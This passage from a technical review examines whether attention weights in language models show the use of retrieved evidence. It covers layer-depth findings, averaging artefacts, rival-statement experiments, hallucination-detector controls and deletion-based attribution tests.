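This result and the finding that deep layers favour the evidence can both be true, because Luo and colleagues measured the amount of attention on the evidence, not its share of the attention on the article. Suppose a middle-layer head puts 0.20 of its attention on the evidence and 0.60 on the other text, while a deep head puts 0.04 on the evidence, 0.02 on the other text and the rest on the sink. The middle head attends five times as much to the evidence, but its evidence share is 25%, against 67% for the deep head.

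An experiment with their document filter suggests that something like this happens. The filter runs a prompt through the first layers of Llama-3.1-8B and then uses heads from the next layer to score an opening instruction and 100 retrieved documents. Starting from the instruction's score, it adds documents in order of attention until the total reaches a threshold, and it stops early if the next document's score is too low. A complete model then answers from the documents it kept. The table gives the average accuracy on five question sets when the filter's heads had no extra training:

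| Layers before the filter's heads | Compression | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 38 times | 12.4% |
| 13 | 6 times | 44.2% |
| 15 | 19 times | 40.9% |
| 23 | 215 times | 26.2% |
| 31 | 216 times | 26.1% |

The model scored 24.3% with no documents and 42.3% with all 100. After 7 layers, the filter seems to have kept the wrong documents, since the answers were worse than with none. After 23 or 31 layers, it kept less than half a document per question on average, so for most questions it must have kept nothing. Either the instruction had already received enough attention to reach the threshold, or no document had a high enough score to be included. The attention probably went to the instruction, because it comes first in the prompt and so contains the token that usually acts as the attention sink.

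At those late layers, attention over the whole prompt would probably be very narrow, but it would not be focused on the evidence, because the documents received hardly any of it. The late states still contained the information, though. When Luo and colleagues trained only the filter's heads, accuracy rose to 43.5% after 23 layers and 41.8% after 31.

An earlier description of attention narrowing with depth has the same ambiguity. In *PyramidKV* (2024), Cai, Zhang and colleagues proposed that attention is spread widely in the lower layers, then concentrates within particular parts of the context, and finally focuses on a few critical tokens in the highest layers. They used this pattern to save memory by storing information about fewer tokens at higher layers. The pattern closely resembles scan-then-focus, but the paper equates the critical tokens with attention sinks, so the final stage is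 not evidence that a model has found the part of the context that answers the question.

Luo and colleagues also found that attention to the first token depends on the documents. They compared the top 20 search results for a question, results 41 to 60, results 81 to 100, and 20 random Wikipedia documents. Attention to the first token was similar for the three sets of search results but substantially higher for the random documents. The first token can therefore take more attention just because the documents are unrelated to the question. Breadth should be calculated over the context tokens alone, using the same documents at every layer.

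### A change in attention that depends on one number

In *LFD*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) divide the layers into three groups. Shallow layers handle local context, middle layers bring in facts from the documents, and deep layers rely mainly on parametric knowledge. Their method combines the word predictions of a chosen middle or late layer with those of the last layer, so that facts from the documents aren't lost in the layers between.

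They support this division with two measures, both taken at the final prompt token. One compares the output of each feed-forward block with and without the evidence in the prompt. The other, DiffAttn, compares each head's attention with what it would be if the head could not attend to the evidence. To calculate it, they set the scores of the evidence tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero and scales up the others in proportion. They then measure how far apart the two attention distributions are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and average the result over the heads.

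DiffAttn looks like a measure of how the whole pattern of attention changes. In fact, it depends on only one property of each head. If a head gives a total weight of $m$ to the evidence, every other weight is divided by $1-m$, and the divergence works out as

$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac12\left[m\log 2 + (1-m)\log\frac{2(1-m)}{2-m} + \log\frac{2}{2-m}\right].$$

DiffAttn is a rescaling of $m$, the share of attention on the evidence, and doesn't depend on how the rest of the attention is spread. With base-2 logarithms, it is about 0.05 when $m$ is 0.1, 0.11 when $m$ is 0.2 and 0.31 when $m$ is 0.5. A head that gives 0.20 to the evidence and 0.80 to a single comma therefore has the same value as one that gives 0.20 to the evidence and spreads the rest over the whole passage.

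Attention on the evidence peaked about two thirds of the way up the layers in all four models. The peak came at layer 21 of 32 in Llama2-7B, 20 of 32 in Mistral-7B, 20 of 30 in DeepSeek-7B and 24 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. In Llama2-7B, attention on the evidence was low up to layer 14 and fell moderately after the peak.

The comparison of feed-forward outputs is harder to interpret. In Llama2-7B, removing the evidence changed the outputs increasingly through the middle layers. In layers 27 to 32, the outputs with and without the evidence became more alike again, by up to 0.1 in cosine similarity (which is 1 for vectors that point the same way). Sun and colleagues attribute this to the growing role of knowledge stored in the model's weights. Yeh and Li drew a similar conclusion from the final states of Llama 4.

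A simpler explanation could account for part of both results. The last layers prepare the next token, and a model that can produce the answer without the evidence will produce the same token when the evidence is there. Its final states should then become similar in the two cases, even if it took the answer from the document when the document was present. Researchers could check this by separating the questions where removing the evidence changes the answer from those where it doesn't. If the late similarity appears only where the answer stays the same, it is weak evidence that deep layers override the document.

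The gains from the decoding method give only limited support for the three-way division. On Natural Questions, Llama2-7B's accuracy was 57.5% with ordinary decoding, 59.5% when Sun and colleagues incorporated the layer their criterion selected, and 59.3% when they used a randomly chosen intermediate layer instead. The choice of layer mattered much more for DeepSeek-7B, where accuracy was 54.1% with the selected layer and 48.6% with a random one.

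These results concern states and amounts of attention, so they neither confirm nor refute a change in breadth. But they conflict with any version of the hypothesis in which the deepest layers attend most to the evidence. In a more accurate version, attention to the evidence would peak about two thirds of the way through the layers and be weaker in the final ones.

### When a "middle" layer is also a "deep" one

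Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Sun and colleagues call layers 15 to 26 of Llama2-7B's 32 layers "middle", while Liu and colleagues' "deeper" half would be layers 17 to 32 in a model of that size. Layer 21, where attention on the evidence peaks, belongs to both groups. It is also in the third quarter of the layers, where Liu and colleagues found the best AUROC. Stating depth as a fraction of the total number of layers avoids this confusion.

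The remaining differences come mostly from what each study measured. The table includes *AttentionRetriever* (Fu, Do and colleagues, 2026), which uses attention to find relevant paragraphs in long documents.

| Study | Attention from | What it measures | Where it is highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Final prompt token | Whether evidence sentences outrank others | Second half of the layers |
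| Luo and colleagues | Question tokens | Amount on the evidence, for each head | Certain heads in the middle layers |
| Sun and colleagues | Final prompt token | Amount on the evidence, in other units | About two thirds of the way up |
| Fu and colleagues | Question tokens | Rank of each relevant paragraph by its largest weight | Mostly the second half |

The question's tokens and the final prompt token may also gather evidence at different depths. The question's tokens could take it from the passage around the middle of the model, and the final prompt token could then collect it from them or return to the passage later. That would fit the first two rows of the table. It would also be a kind of two-stage process, but one involving different tokens rather than a single token whose attention starts broad and then narrows. Testing this would require measuring both the question's tokens and the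 final prompt token in the same model on the same prompts.

Differences between questions can be as large as differences between layers. Luo and colleagues ranked the sentences of an article by the attention they received at layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, and counted how many it took to reach 80% of the total. The average was 39 sentences for questions that depend on one sentence or paragraph, and 63 for questions that combine information from across the article. This count measures breadth properly, and it shows that attention at a middle layer can be quite broad even when the answer depends on one sentence or paragraph. However, it covers only one layer. Repeating the count at layers 8, 20 and 28 would have tested directly whether attention narrows.

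### Moving between facts without narrowing

Questions that need several linked facts raise another problem, because attention can move from one fact to another without becoming narrower. Fu and colleagues give the example of a question about Chicago's population at the time of the Great Fire. The model needs the date of the fire, 1871, before it can select the relevant population figure.

They tested such questions on Llama-3.2 3B, Qwen-2.5 3B and Mistral 7B, using MuSiQue, a dataset that splits each question into simpler sub-questions and marks the paragraph that answers each one. At each layer, they averaged the attention weights over the heads and ranked the paragraphs by the largest weight from any question token to any token in the paragraph. The paragraph for the first sub-question tended to rank higher in earlier layers, and the paragraphs for sub-questions that depend on it tended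 to rank higher in later layers. They conclude that the model gathers the information for the later steps as it goes through the layers.

The order is suggestive, but the raw averages are uneven, and Fu and colleagues draw the trend from a fourth-degree polynomial fitted to them. Scoring each paragraph by its single largest attention weight also means that one attention sink can give a paragraph the top score. The paragraph for the last sub-question also contains the final answer, so deep layers might attend to it most only because the model is about to copy that answer. The sub-questions in between are more informative because their answers are not the final one, so a consistent order among them would be harder to explain by copying.

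A shift of this kind can look like narrowing if the researcher marks only part of the evidence. Suppose a model gives 60% of its context attention to the paragraph about the fire and 10% to the one about the population at layer 10, and the reverse at layer 18. The evidence's share is 70% at both layers if the researcher counts both paragraphs, but it rises from 10% to 60% if they count only the population paragraph, which contains the answer. The effective number of tokens would be about the same at both layers if the paragraphs are similar in length.

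AAG has this limitation because it counts only the answer's tokens. For HotpotQA, a researcher should record the share of attention each supporting sentence receives. A fall in one sentence's share doesn't mean the model has stopped using that fact. Fu and colleagues point out that background information may get little attention at later layers because the token states already contain it.

### How averages can create two stages

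Averaging over heads can make attention appear to narrow across layers even when every head is narrow at every layer. For example, a model might have eight heads per layer, each of which puts all its context attention on one token. At layer 6 the eight heads attend to eight different tokens, and at layer 12 they all attend to "Paul". Averaging the weights over heads before computing the effective number of tokens gives 8 at layer 6 and 1 at layer 12. Computing the effective number for each head and then averaging gives 1 at both layers.

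The eight heads at layer 6 together attend to eight words, so one could fairly call the layer's behaviour a scan. But these are specialised heads attending to different words, which is different from each head attending broadly. The heads at layer 12 are also separate components with their own parameters, so no head changes from broad to narrow attention. Reporting the effective number both for individual heads and for the layer as a whole shows which pattern is present. A large gap between the two numbers means that the heads in a layer attend to different things.

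Averaging across heads can also hide one focused head among many broad ones. This may be why Luo and colleagues found individual heads that attended strongly to the evidence at a depth where Liu and colleagues' head-averaged AUROC was still moderate, though the two studies used different tokens and data.

Averaging over prompts can produce both stages from prompts that each show at most one. In this invented example, half of the prompts behave in one way and half in another:

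| Prompts | Context attention, layer 6 → layer 12 | Evidence share, layer 6 → layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.60 → 0.20 | 10% → 10% |
| Other half | 0.20 → 0.20 | 10% → 50% |
| Average | 0.40 → 0.20 | 10% → 30% |

High attention to the context at layer 6 and a narrower focus on the evidence at layer 12 occur in different prompts, and no prompt shows both. Averaging over all the prompts hides this, so the model appears to take in a lot of context and then concentrate on the evidence. A researcher can catch the error by counting the prompts in which both changes occur.

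Averaging can also hide a real pattern when its timing differs between prompts. If attention narrows suddenly at layer 7 in some prompts and at layer 11 in others, the average declines gradually between those layers. Showing a sample of individual curves next to the average helps with both problems, if the researcher picks the sample at random.

### What a direct test would look like

Testing the claim about breadth on OLMoE would take little compute. For each NQ-Swap prompt, the researcher would record the final prompt token's attention weights in every head at every layer, in both the untuned and the router-tuned model, and compute the effective number and the evidence share. The researcher should fix the layers to compare in advance, or choose them on separate prompts, because 16 layers will nearly always include a broad one followed by a narrow one.

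If the effective number falls and the evidence share rises between layers 6 and 12 in most prompts, attention narrows as the hypothesis requires. If the effective number falls but the evidence share does not rise, that would suggest attention is narrowing onto sinks or some other token in the passage. If the effective number does not change, that would count against the hypothesis, even if the deeper layer gave more attention to the answer.

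Bai and colleagues also attribute the pattern to the experts that router tuning brings into use, which requires a comparison between the models as well as between the layers. A suitable measure is

$$D = \ln\frac{N_6^{\text{tuned}}}{N_{12}^{\text{tuned}}} - \ln\frac{N_6^{\text{untuned}}}{N_{12}^{\text{untuned}}},$$

where $N_6$ and $N_{12}$ are the effective numbers at the two layers. Suppose the untuned model goes from 60 tokens to 15 and the tuned one from 60 to 10. Attention narrows by a factor of 4 in one and 6 in the other, so tuning has strengthened the narrowing by a factor of 1.5, and $D$ is 0.41. If $D$ is close to zero, the model narrowed its attention just as much before tuning, and the narrowing can't explain why its scores improved. Given how strongly ordinary models already favour the evidence in their deeper layers, that is a real possibility.

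The test should look at the breadth of attention across all layers as well as at the two chosen points, because a model whose attention narrows steadily from the first layer to the last would also be broader at layer 6 than at layer 12, without having a separate scanning stage. If there are two stages, breadth should stay high through the middle layers and then drop over a few layers. The AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B rises from 59 to 75 to 92 and then levels off, which looks more like attention moving gradually toward the evidence until about three quarters of the way through the layers.

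## Testing whether attention on the evidence predicts a correct answer

To be useful as a diagnostic, attention on the evidence should indicate whether a model is likely to answer a particular prompt correctly. Liu, Amjad and colleagues saw with SELFELICIT that a model's deeper layers can attend more to the evidence than to other text even when the model answers wrongly. Bai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between attention and performance, but they compared differently tuned versions of a model, not individual questions, so their result doesn't show whether attention predicts a correct answer to a given prompt.

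### Recording attention and loss together

The test requires two numbers from the same run of the model. One is the attention on the evidence, which is the sum of the attention weights from the final prompt token to the evidence tokens. The other is the *loss*, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, measured in *nats*. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Loss is more informative than marking the answer right or wrong, because it changes when the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.6, even though the model's answer stays the same.

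The researcher then fits a line that predicts the loss from the attention, and reports $R^2$, the share of the variance in loss that the line explains. This figure is hard to interpret without the same figure for simpler predictors, such as the length of the prompt or the position of the evidence, and for attention combined with them. Suppose that the number of contradictory statements in a prompt explains 50% of the variance, attention explains 55%, and the two together explain 58%. Attention is the better single predictor, but it explains only 8 percentage points more of the variance when added to the count of contradictions, which the researcher can get without access to the model's internals.

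### Finding one code among many statements

Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, ran this test on five open models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters: two Qwen2.5 models, SmolLM2-1.7B, OLMo-2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each prompt contains a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends with a question about the river's code. Liu built four versions of each prompt:

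| Condition | What surrounds the evidence |
|---|---|
| Short | Nothing |
| Neutral | Random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence |
| Competing | Statements of the same form, about nouns drawn at random from a list of 51 |
| Masked | Filler that the model can't attend to, with every token's position unchanged |

Except for the short version, the prompts have the same length and the evidence is in the same place. Liu defines the loss in a condition as $\ln(p_{\text{short}}/p_{\text{condition}})$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct code, so the loss measures how much the surrounding text lowers that probability.

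Liu picked the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in the short version, then averaged their attention on the evidence in each condition. Choosing heads by their attention, without looking at the loss, avoids selecting them because they happen to correlate with the result.

The main analysis covers 126,473 trials with prompts of 512 to 2,048 tokens. The predictors are $\ln(1/a)$, where $a$ is the attention on the evidence, and the logarithm of the prompt's length. The last two columns show the average loss in nats, split by whether another statement gives the river a different code.

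| Model | Trials | Variance explained by attention | Variance explained by length | Loss, no rival code | Loss, at least one rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32,318 | 35% | 3% | 0.18 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40,632 | 58% | 5% | 0.02 | 2.24 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 9,325 | 41% | 7% | 0.02 | 1.38 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 42,005 | 35% | 2% | 0.06 | 2.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,193 | 45% | 8% | 0.34 | 3.24 |

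Softmax offers a simple explanation for why rival statements matter and context length hardly does. If each statement is one token and a head gives the evidence a score of 5, a thousand neutral tokens with scores of −3 would leave the evidence with 75% of the attention. A single rival with a score of 5, and no filler, would leave it with 50%.

The results for neutral text fit this account. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, 32,000 tokens of random numbers caused a median loss of 0.004 nats, compared with 4.76 for the same length of competing statements. OLMo-2-1B was the exception, losing 0.57 nats with only 2,048 tokens of neutral text.

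Statements about other nouns also barely lowered accuracy. A 512-token prompt contained 0.8 rivals on average, which implies about 40 competing statements across the 51 nouns. When none of the competing statements in a prompt was about the queried noun, accuracy stayed between 0.97 and 1.00.

The abstract reports that "a single statement" with a rival code multiplies the loss by 9 to 110. Those ratios match the last two columns of the table, which compare prompts with no rivals to prompts with *at least* one, many of which contained several. With exactly one rival at 2,048 tokens, the loss on Qwen2.5-1.5B still rose roughly 45-fold, from 0.03 to 1.37.

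### A question with two right answers

Nothing in these prompts marks 4821 as the true code. If another sentence gives the river's code as 7730, a perfect reader would have no reason to prefer either. A reader who divided the probability evenly between the original and $n$ rivals would have a loss of $\ln(n+1)$. Here is that figure next to Liu's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens:

| Rival codes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
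|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss | 0.03 | 1.37 | 2.24 | 2.48 | 2.71 | 3.26 | 3.45 |
| Loss from an even split | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.79 | 1.95 or more |

One would expect the ambiguity alone to produce about half of the measured loss, and a larger share in longer prompts. The number of rivals grows with length, reaching an average of 50.5 at 32,000 tokens, so there should be about 13 at 8,000 tokens. An even split would then give a loss of 2.6 nats, compared with the measured median of 2.82.

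If a model copies codes from the statements it attends to, a rival statement will draw both attention and probability away from the correct one. Attention and loss will then be correlated even if the model has processed every statement correctly. Liu's result is therefore good evidence that attention tracks which of several stated values the model will output, but weaker evidence that attention can identify a model that has failed to find the answer.

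As attention on the evidence falls, the loss also rises faster than it would if the model simply copied the answer. With simple copying, the answer's probability would be proportional to the attention, so halving the attention would halve the probability. On Qwen2.5-1.5B the fitted slope is 2.22, so halving the attention divides the probability by about 4.7. The other models' slopes range from 1.40 to 3.97, and Liu does not propose a single law for all of them.

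### What attention adds once the rivals are known

In prompts without a rival code, attention on the evidence explains only 2 to 10% of the variance in loss. Attention may predict little beyond the presence of a rival, or there may be too little loss to explain, since three of the five models had a loss of 0.06 nats or less in these prompts.

Liu found that adding the number of rivals to a prediction based on attention raised $R^2$ by at most 0.04. The paper does not report how much attention adds once the number of rivals is known. A researcher would need that figure to decide whether measuring attention is worth the trouble.

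Liu plots 4,500 trials of Qwen2.5-1.5B on prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, each containing at least one competing statement. Attention explains 32% of the variance in these trials, and log length explains 2%. The number of competing statements grows roughly in proportion to length, so their count would probably explain little more than length does. Attention therefore seems to reflect something more than their number, perhaps their position relative to the evidence.

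The relation also has a threshold. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stays near zero until attention on the evidence falls to about 0.35, roughly half its level in the short prompts, and then rises steeply. The other models have different thresholds. Such a threshold would make relative measures such as CAG misleading. Rises from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.25 to 0.375 are both gains of 50%, but only the second crosses the threshold. The value of 0.35 is for the average of eight selected heads, so it can't be applied to an average of all the heads in a layer.

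Liu calls the result "predictive, not causal" because both numbers come from the same run and the study did not test how changing attention affects the loss. A rival code could lower attention on the evidence and separately make its own digits more probable.

### Hiding neutral text does more harm than showing it

The masked condition comes from an earlier experiment by Du and colleagues, who hid the filler from the model's attention while leaving the evidence at its original distance from the question. Accuracy still fell, and they concluded that length by itself lowers accuracy. Liu repeated their procedure on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and also found that accuracy fell.

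In the code task, Liu compared masked filler with the same filler left visible. On Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, random numbers lowered accuracy by 46 points when masked and not at all when visible. For the three kinds of neutral filler, accuracy was 0.96 to 0.99 with the text visible and 0.48 to 0.54 with it masked. Liu attributes the drop to the long gap that masking leaves in the positions, since the model was not trained on such gaps. The size of the effect depends on the model, and in Qwen2.5-0.5B the penalty from masking was only 0.1 to 0.4 nats.

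Visible padding can lower accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% on MMLU without padding. With 4,096 tokens of padding, it scored 57.5% when the padding was visible neutral text, 53.9% when that text was hidden, and 36.0% when the padding was visible blank space. Added length may lower accuracy on reasoning questions even though it doesn't when the task is to look up a code.

A researcher who masks part of a context to see whether the answer changes should also mask an irrelevant part of the same size at a similar position. If that also makes the answer worse, some of the damage comes from the masking itself.

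### Attention on documents in real retrieval

Liu's test is simpler than one with retrieved documents, because its evidence repeats the question almost word for word and the answer is a number to copy. *ReAttn* (2026), which ranks documents by the attention they receive, describes a bias towards phrases that resemble the question, so irrelevant documents with the right words score highly. The method gives less weight to question words that appear in many of the candidate documents. In the Moon prompt, "the first steps" might attract attention because it resembles the question, even in a passage about walking on the Moon that doesn't name the astronaut.

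A document's position in the prompt also affects how much attention it receives. *Attention Basin* (2025) describes a method that first maps which positions a model attends to most and then reorders the documents accordingly. On multi-hop questions and on tasks with solved examples in the prompt, this reordering consistently outperformed the baselines across 10 models. If position alone can change both attention and accuracy, it can also produce a correlation between them.

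In *Attention Weights as an Indicator*, Jin, Song and colleagues (2026) studied how attention weights depend on document quality and position, token type and aggregation method. They then used the weights to rank documents, decide where to place them and filter out irrelevant ones, which improved on the baselines without any training. Attention evidently contains usable information about which documents matter, but these results don't establish that it predicts whether the model will answer a given prompt correctly.

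*BEE-RAG* (2025) reports that attention entropy rises with context length, meaning that attention spreads more widely, and suggests that this may harm performance because the model focuses less on important segments. If the added documents are on the same topic as the question, this is compatible with Liu's finding that filler is harmless, because such documents add competition as well as length. An experiment that adds only retrieved documents can't separate the effect of competition from that of length.

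### The context and parametric scores of ReDeEP

Much work on realistic retrieval tries to detect *hallucinations*, meaning statements that the documents contradict or don't support. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two scores for each token of a response, developed on Llama2-7B-chat with RAGTruth, a dataset of responses in which human annotators marked the hallucinations.

The *external context score* belongs to a single head. It starts from the 10% of context tokens that receive the most attention from the current token, averages their states at the last layer, and compares the result with the current token's own last-layer state:

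$$E_n = \cos\Big(\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{j\in I} x_j^{L},\; x_n^{L}\Big).$$

Here $I$ is the set of attended tokens, $L$ is the last layer and $n$ is the current token. The *parametric knowledge score* of a feed-forward block is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the word probabilities that the logit lens gives before and after the block. The idea is that feed-forward blocks store much of a model's parametric knowledge, so a large change suggests that the model is using that knowledge.

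In 1,006 of Llama2-7B's 1,024 heads, the context score was higher on average for truthful responses than for hallucinated ones. We probably can't learn much about individual heads from such a uniform result. All the heads compare their tokens with the same final state $x_n^L$, so any general difference between the two groups of responses would shift every score at once. RAGTruth mixes question answering, news summaries and descriptions of data, and a higher rate of hallucination in one of these tasks could be enough to create such a difference.

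For detection, Sun, Zang and colleagues selected the most informative heads and feed-forward blocks and combined their scores in a weighted sum. On RAGTruth, the version that works on chunks of text reached an AUROC of 0.746 with Llama2-7B and 0.824 with Llama2-13B, where 0.5 is chance. It narrowly led the comparison, in which SEP, a method that estimates uncertainty from a model's internal states, scored 0.714 and 0.809.

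In the comparison with simpler predictors, four baselines, including perplexity, have the same results for both models to the fourth decimal place. Perplexity is calculated from a model's own probabilities, so two different models should not match this closely, and some of these figures are probably mislabelled. This matters because output uncertainty is the obvious alternative to an attention score and takes little compute. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) reports a strong correlation between a model's uncertainty about its next token and answers that depart from the context.

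An appendix to *ReDeEP* tests whether attention heads missed the right text when the model hallucinated. For each hallucinated passage, the researchers found the span of the documents with the highest average attention and asked GPT-4o whether that span could show that the response conflicted with the documents. GPT-4o's answer was yes in 77.5% of cases. In another check, which left out responses with a high parametric score, the span contained information from a truthful answer 65.2% of the time. Sun, Zang and colleagues conclude that the model usually attends to the right text and then loses the information.

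They don't give the same percentages for truthful responses or for random spans. If random spans passed 60% of the time, a rate of 65.2% would be unremarkable. Still, the conclusion agrees with the paper on context decoding, which finds that when models answer wrongly, they have often recognised the retrieved context but not given it enough priority.

This seems to conflict with Liu's finding that attention falls when the answer gets worse, but the errors are of different kinds. Liu's prompts contain contradictory statements that compete for attention, whereas the documents in the *ReDeEP* experiments are accurate and the model adds something they don't contain. Attention on the evidence should therefore predict errors from contradictory documents better than errors from parametric knowledge.

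The division into context and parametric knowledge may also be too simple. In *TPA*, Lu, Lu and colleagues object that it leaves out the question, the tokens the model has already written and the final normalisation. They divide each token's probability among seven sources, one of which is the retrieved context. On this view, low attention to the context is not a sign that the model is relying on parametric knowledge, since it may be continuing from its own earlier words.

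Sun, Zang and colleagues went beyond correlation in one experiment, where they substituted random noise for the attention scores of 32 heads that tend to copy tokens. The truthful answers became less probable. Doing the same to matched heads in the same layers had less effect. But the noise also disrupts attention to the question and the response, so the result shows that these heads matter, but not that the effect comes from disrupted attention to the documents.

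### Detectors that barely need the documents

Many studies of hallucination use *teacher forcing*, which means giving a model a finished answer and recording its internal states as it processes each token. Each correct answer is paired with a false one, and a probe learns to distinguish them from the model's states. A high score would suggest that the states encode whether the answer agrees with the documents.

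Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, tested whether probes need the retrieved documents by comparing them on three kinds of input: the answer alone, the question and answer, and the question, context and answer together. The probes used hidden states and logit lens readings across layers. In a stress test with false answers written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the probe that received only the answer nearly matched the one that received all three. It had no documents to check the answer against, so it must have picked up differences in the answers themselves.

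On PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, the picture was mixed. With the full input, a probe reached an AUPRC of 0.97. AUPRC measures how well a probe ranks positive examples above negative ones, and its chance level equals the share of positive examples. Magata and Shimomura report that the answer alone accounts for 80.6% of the signal above the baseline, which corresponds to

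$$\frac{A_{\text{answer}} - b}{A_{\text{full}} - b} = 0.806,$$

where $A$ is the AUPRC and $b$ the baseline. If half of the examples were positive, the answer-only probe would score about 0.88. The documents do add something, but a researcher who saw only the 0.97 would greatly overestimate how much.

They also trained probes on shuffled labels and on answers replaced by meaningless hashes. These controls indicated that the signal came from the natural wording of the answers, not from a simple leak in the experimental code. On TruthfulQA, whose short answers were written by people, the answer alone was much less informative.

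*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports an even simpler shortcut. It examines four datasets whose prompts contain both the correct and the false answer. On one of them, HaluEval, a score that only compares the wording of the two answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using a language model.

These results concern probes on states. Evidence attention at the final prompt token is measured before the model generates any answer, so this shortcut can't affect it. The shortcut can affect measures that use attention from the answer tokens, like those of Han and colleagues, and any logit lens curve computed over the tokens of a finished answer.

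### Controls for a diagnostic

Each of these problems suggests a control that a researcher can run before claiming that a measurement reflects the use of retrieved text.

| Control | What the researcher does | Result that counts against the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Trains the same kind of detector on answers without the question or documents | It separates right from wrong almost as well |
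| Shuffled documents | Puts the same documents in several different orders | The score follows the position more than the document |
| Irrelevant documents | Replaces the documents with unrelated ones of equal length | The score still predicts which questions the model gets right |
| Held-out datasets | Fixes all settings on one dataset and applies them to another | The prediction falls to chance |

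The control with irrelevant documents deals with questions that the model can answer from parametric knowledge. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found many correct answers where the context was insufficient and frequent hallucinations where it was sufficient. If the model ignores the documents on easy questions, as *RePCS* (2025) warns, these questions could have both high attention and correct answers even though the two are unrelated. Running each question once without documents, and analysing separately those the model gets right, reduces this problem.

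The replacement documents should have the same number of tokens, since total attention depends on length. Attention will still change, because some of it shifts from random documents to the first token. Luo and colleagues suggest using this shift to judge relevance. A fall in attention to the documents may therefore reflect only that they are off topic. Liu's results are a reason to also include documents that resemble the evidence but give a different answer, because neutral text may be too easy to ignore.

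Held-out datasets matter because these detectors have many adjustable parts. *ReDeEP* requires choosing attention heads, feed-forward blocks and the weights that combine them. *LUMINA*, which presents a later detector built on the same two signals, argues that existing methods need extensive tuning, which limits how well they work on new data.

A detector that does well on one dataset may fail on another. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detectors, including SAPLMA, a probe trained on hidden states. SAPLMA reached an AUROC of about 0.91 on HaluBench, a collection of questions from several fields. On RAGTruth, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, and none was significantly better than chance.

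SAPLMA scored 0.70 and 0.80 on RAGTruth in the *ReDeEP* comparison, so the same method on the same dataset gave very different results in two papers. The difference in models may be the reason. Hussain and Kantarcioglu mainly used Llama-3.3-70B, which is newer than RAGTruth, so it was probably processing responses that other models had written. Its internal states might then contain little about why those models went wrong. A researcher who sets a threshold on one model should therefore test it again on any new model, using responses that the new model wrote.

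## Testing by intervention whether the model depends on what it attends to

A model can attend to a passage without using it, and recorded attention weights can't show the difference. Researchers argued over this for older networks long before anyone measured attention to retrieved documents. Since then they have developed ways to test for use by changing what a model can read and checking whether its answer changes.

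### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

By 2019, many language-processing models used attention, and researchers often presented the attention weights as a guide to which words mattered. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this on a variety of tasks and concluded that the weights largely fail as explanations. The weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how much the output would change if the input changed slightly. Jain and Wallace also found very different weights that gave the same prediction. For example, if a model still judges a film review positive after a researcher moves most of its attention from "brilliant" to "performances", the original weight on "brilliant" doesn't explain much about the judgment.

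Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this experiment detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them, which let researchers set the weights to combinations the trained model might never produce. They also questioned both criteria, arguing that a disagreement between two measures of importance doesn't show that attention is the wrong one, and that finding a second set of weights that works doesn't refute the first, because attention can be one explanation among several.

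The dispute led to several attempts to improve attention as an explanation. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists guided training, sparser attention and Kobayashi and colleagues' correction for the length of value vectors. It also cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers should worry about attention when other methods already measure importance. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a later overview concluded that whether attention works as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

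Most of the networks at the centre of the dispute were recurrent, meaning they process text word by word. The state at "performances" could therefore already contain information about "brilliant", which may be why moving the attention changed so little. Transformers have the same problem at every layer. As Yu and Ha (2026) explain in *Warranted Attention*, a weight is the proportion read from an item, not how strongly that item supports the prediction.

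### Removing a passage

The simplest intervention is to delete part of the prompt, run the model again and compare the answers. This needs no access to the model's internals, so it works on closed models. If deleting the sentence about Paul changes the answer from "Paul" to "Neil Armstrong", that sentence is *necessary* for the answer. If the model still answers "Paul" when that sentence is the only one left, it is *sufficient*.

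Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, use deletion to find the sentence behind an answer. The model first answers from the full context. They then remove one sentence at a time, feed the same answer back in, and measure how far the predicted probabilities shift at each answer token:

$$S(c) = \sum_{t=1}^{r} \text{JSD}\big(P_t(\cdot \mid C),\; P_t(\cdot \mid C \setminus c)\big).$$

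Here $C$ is the context, $c$ is the removed sentence, $r$ is the number of answer tokens, $P_t$ is the distribution from which the model predicts token $t$, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In one example, the model answers "A mosquito has two wings", and removing the sentence that mentions "a pair of wings" shifts the prediction most at "two". On three question-answering datasets, the top-scoring sentence matched the annotated evidence more often than with earlier methods, by over 10% on average. The method takes one extra run per sentence, which means an average of 94 extra runs for each context in MuSiQue, one of the three datasets.

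Deletion gives a false negative when the evidence is redundant. If two sentences name Paul, the model can answer from either, so deleting one changes little. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest flagging an answer as having little evidence when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, reasoning that the model must then have used parametric knowledge or the passages must be irrelevant. But two copies of the evidence could produce the same low scores. Deleting both copies together would distinguish this case from the other two.

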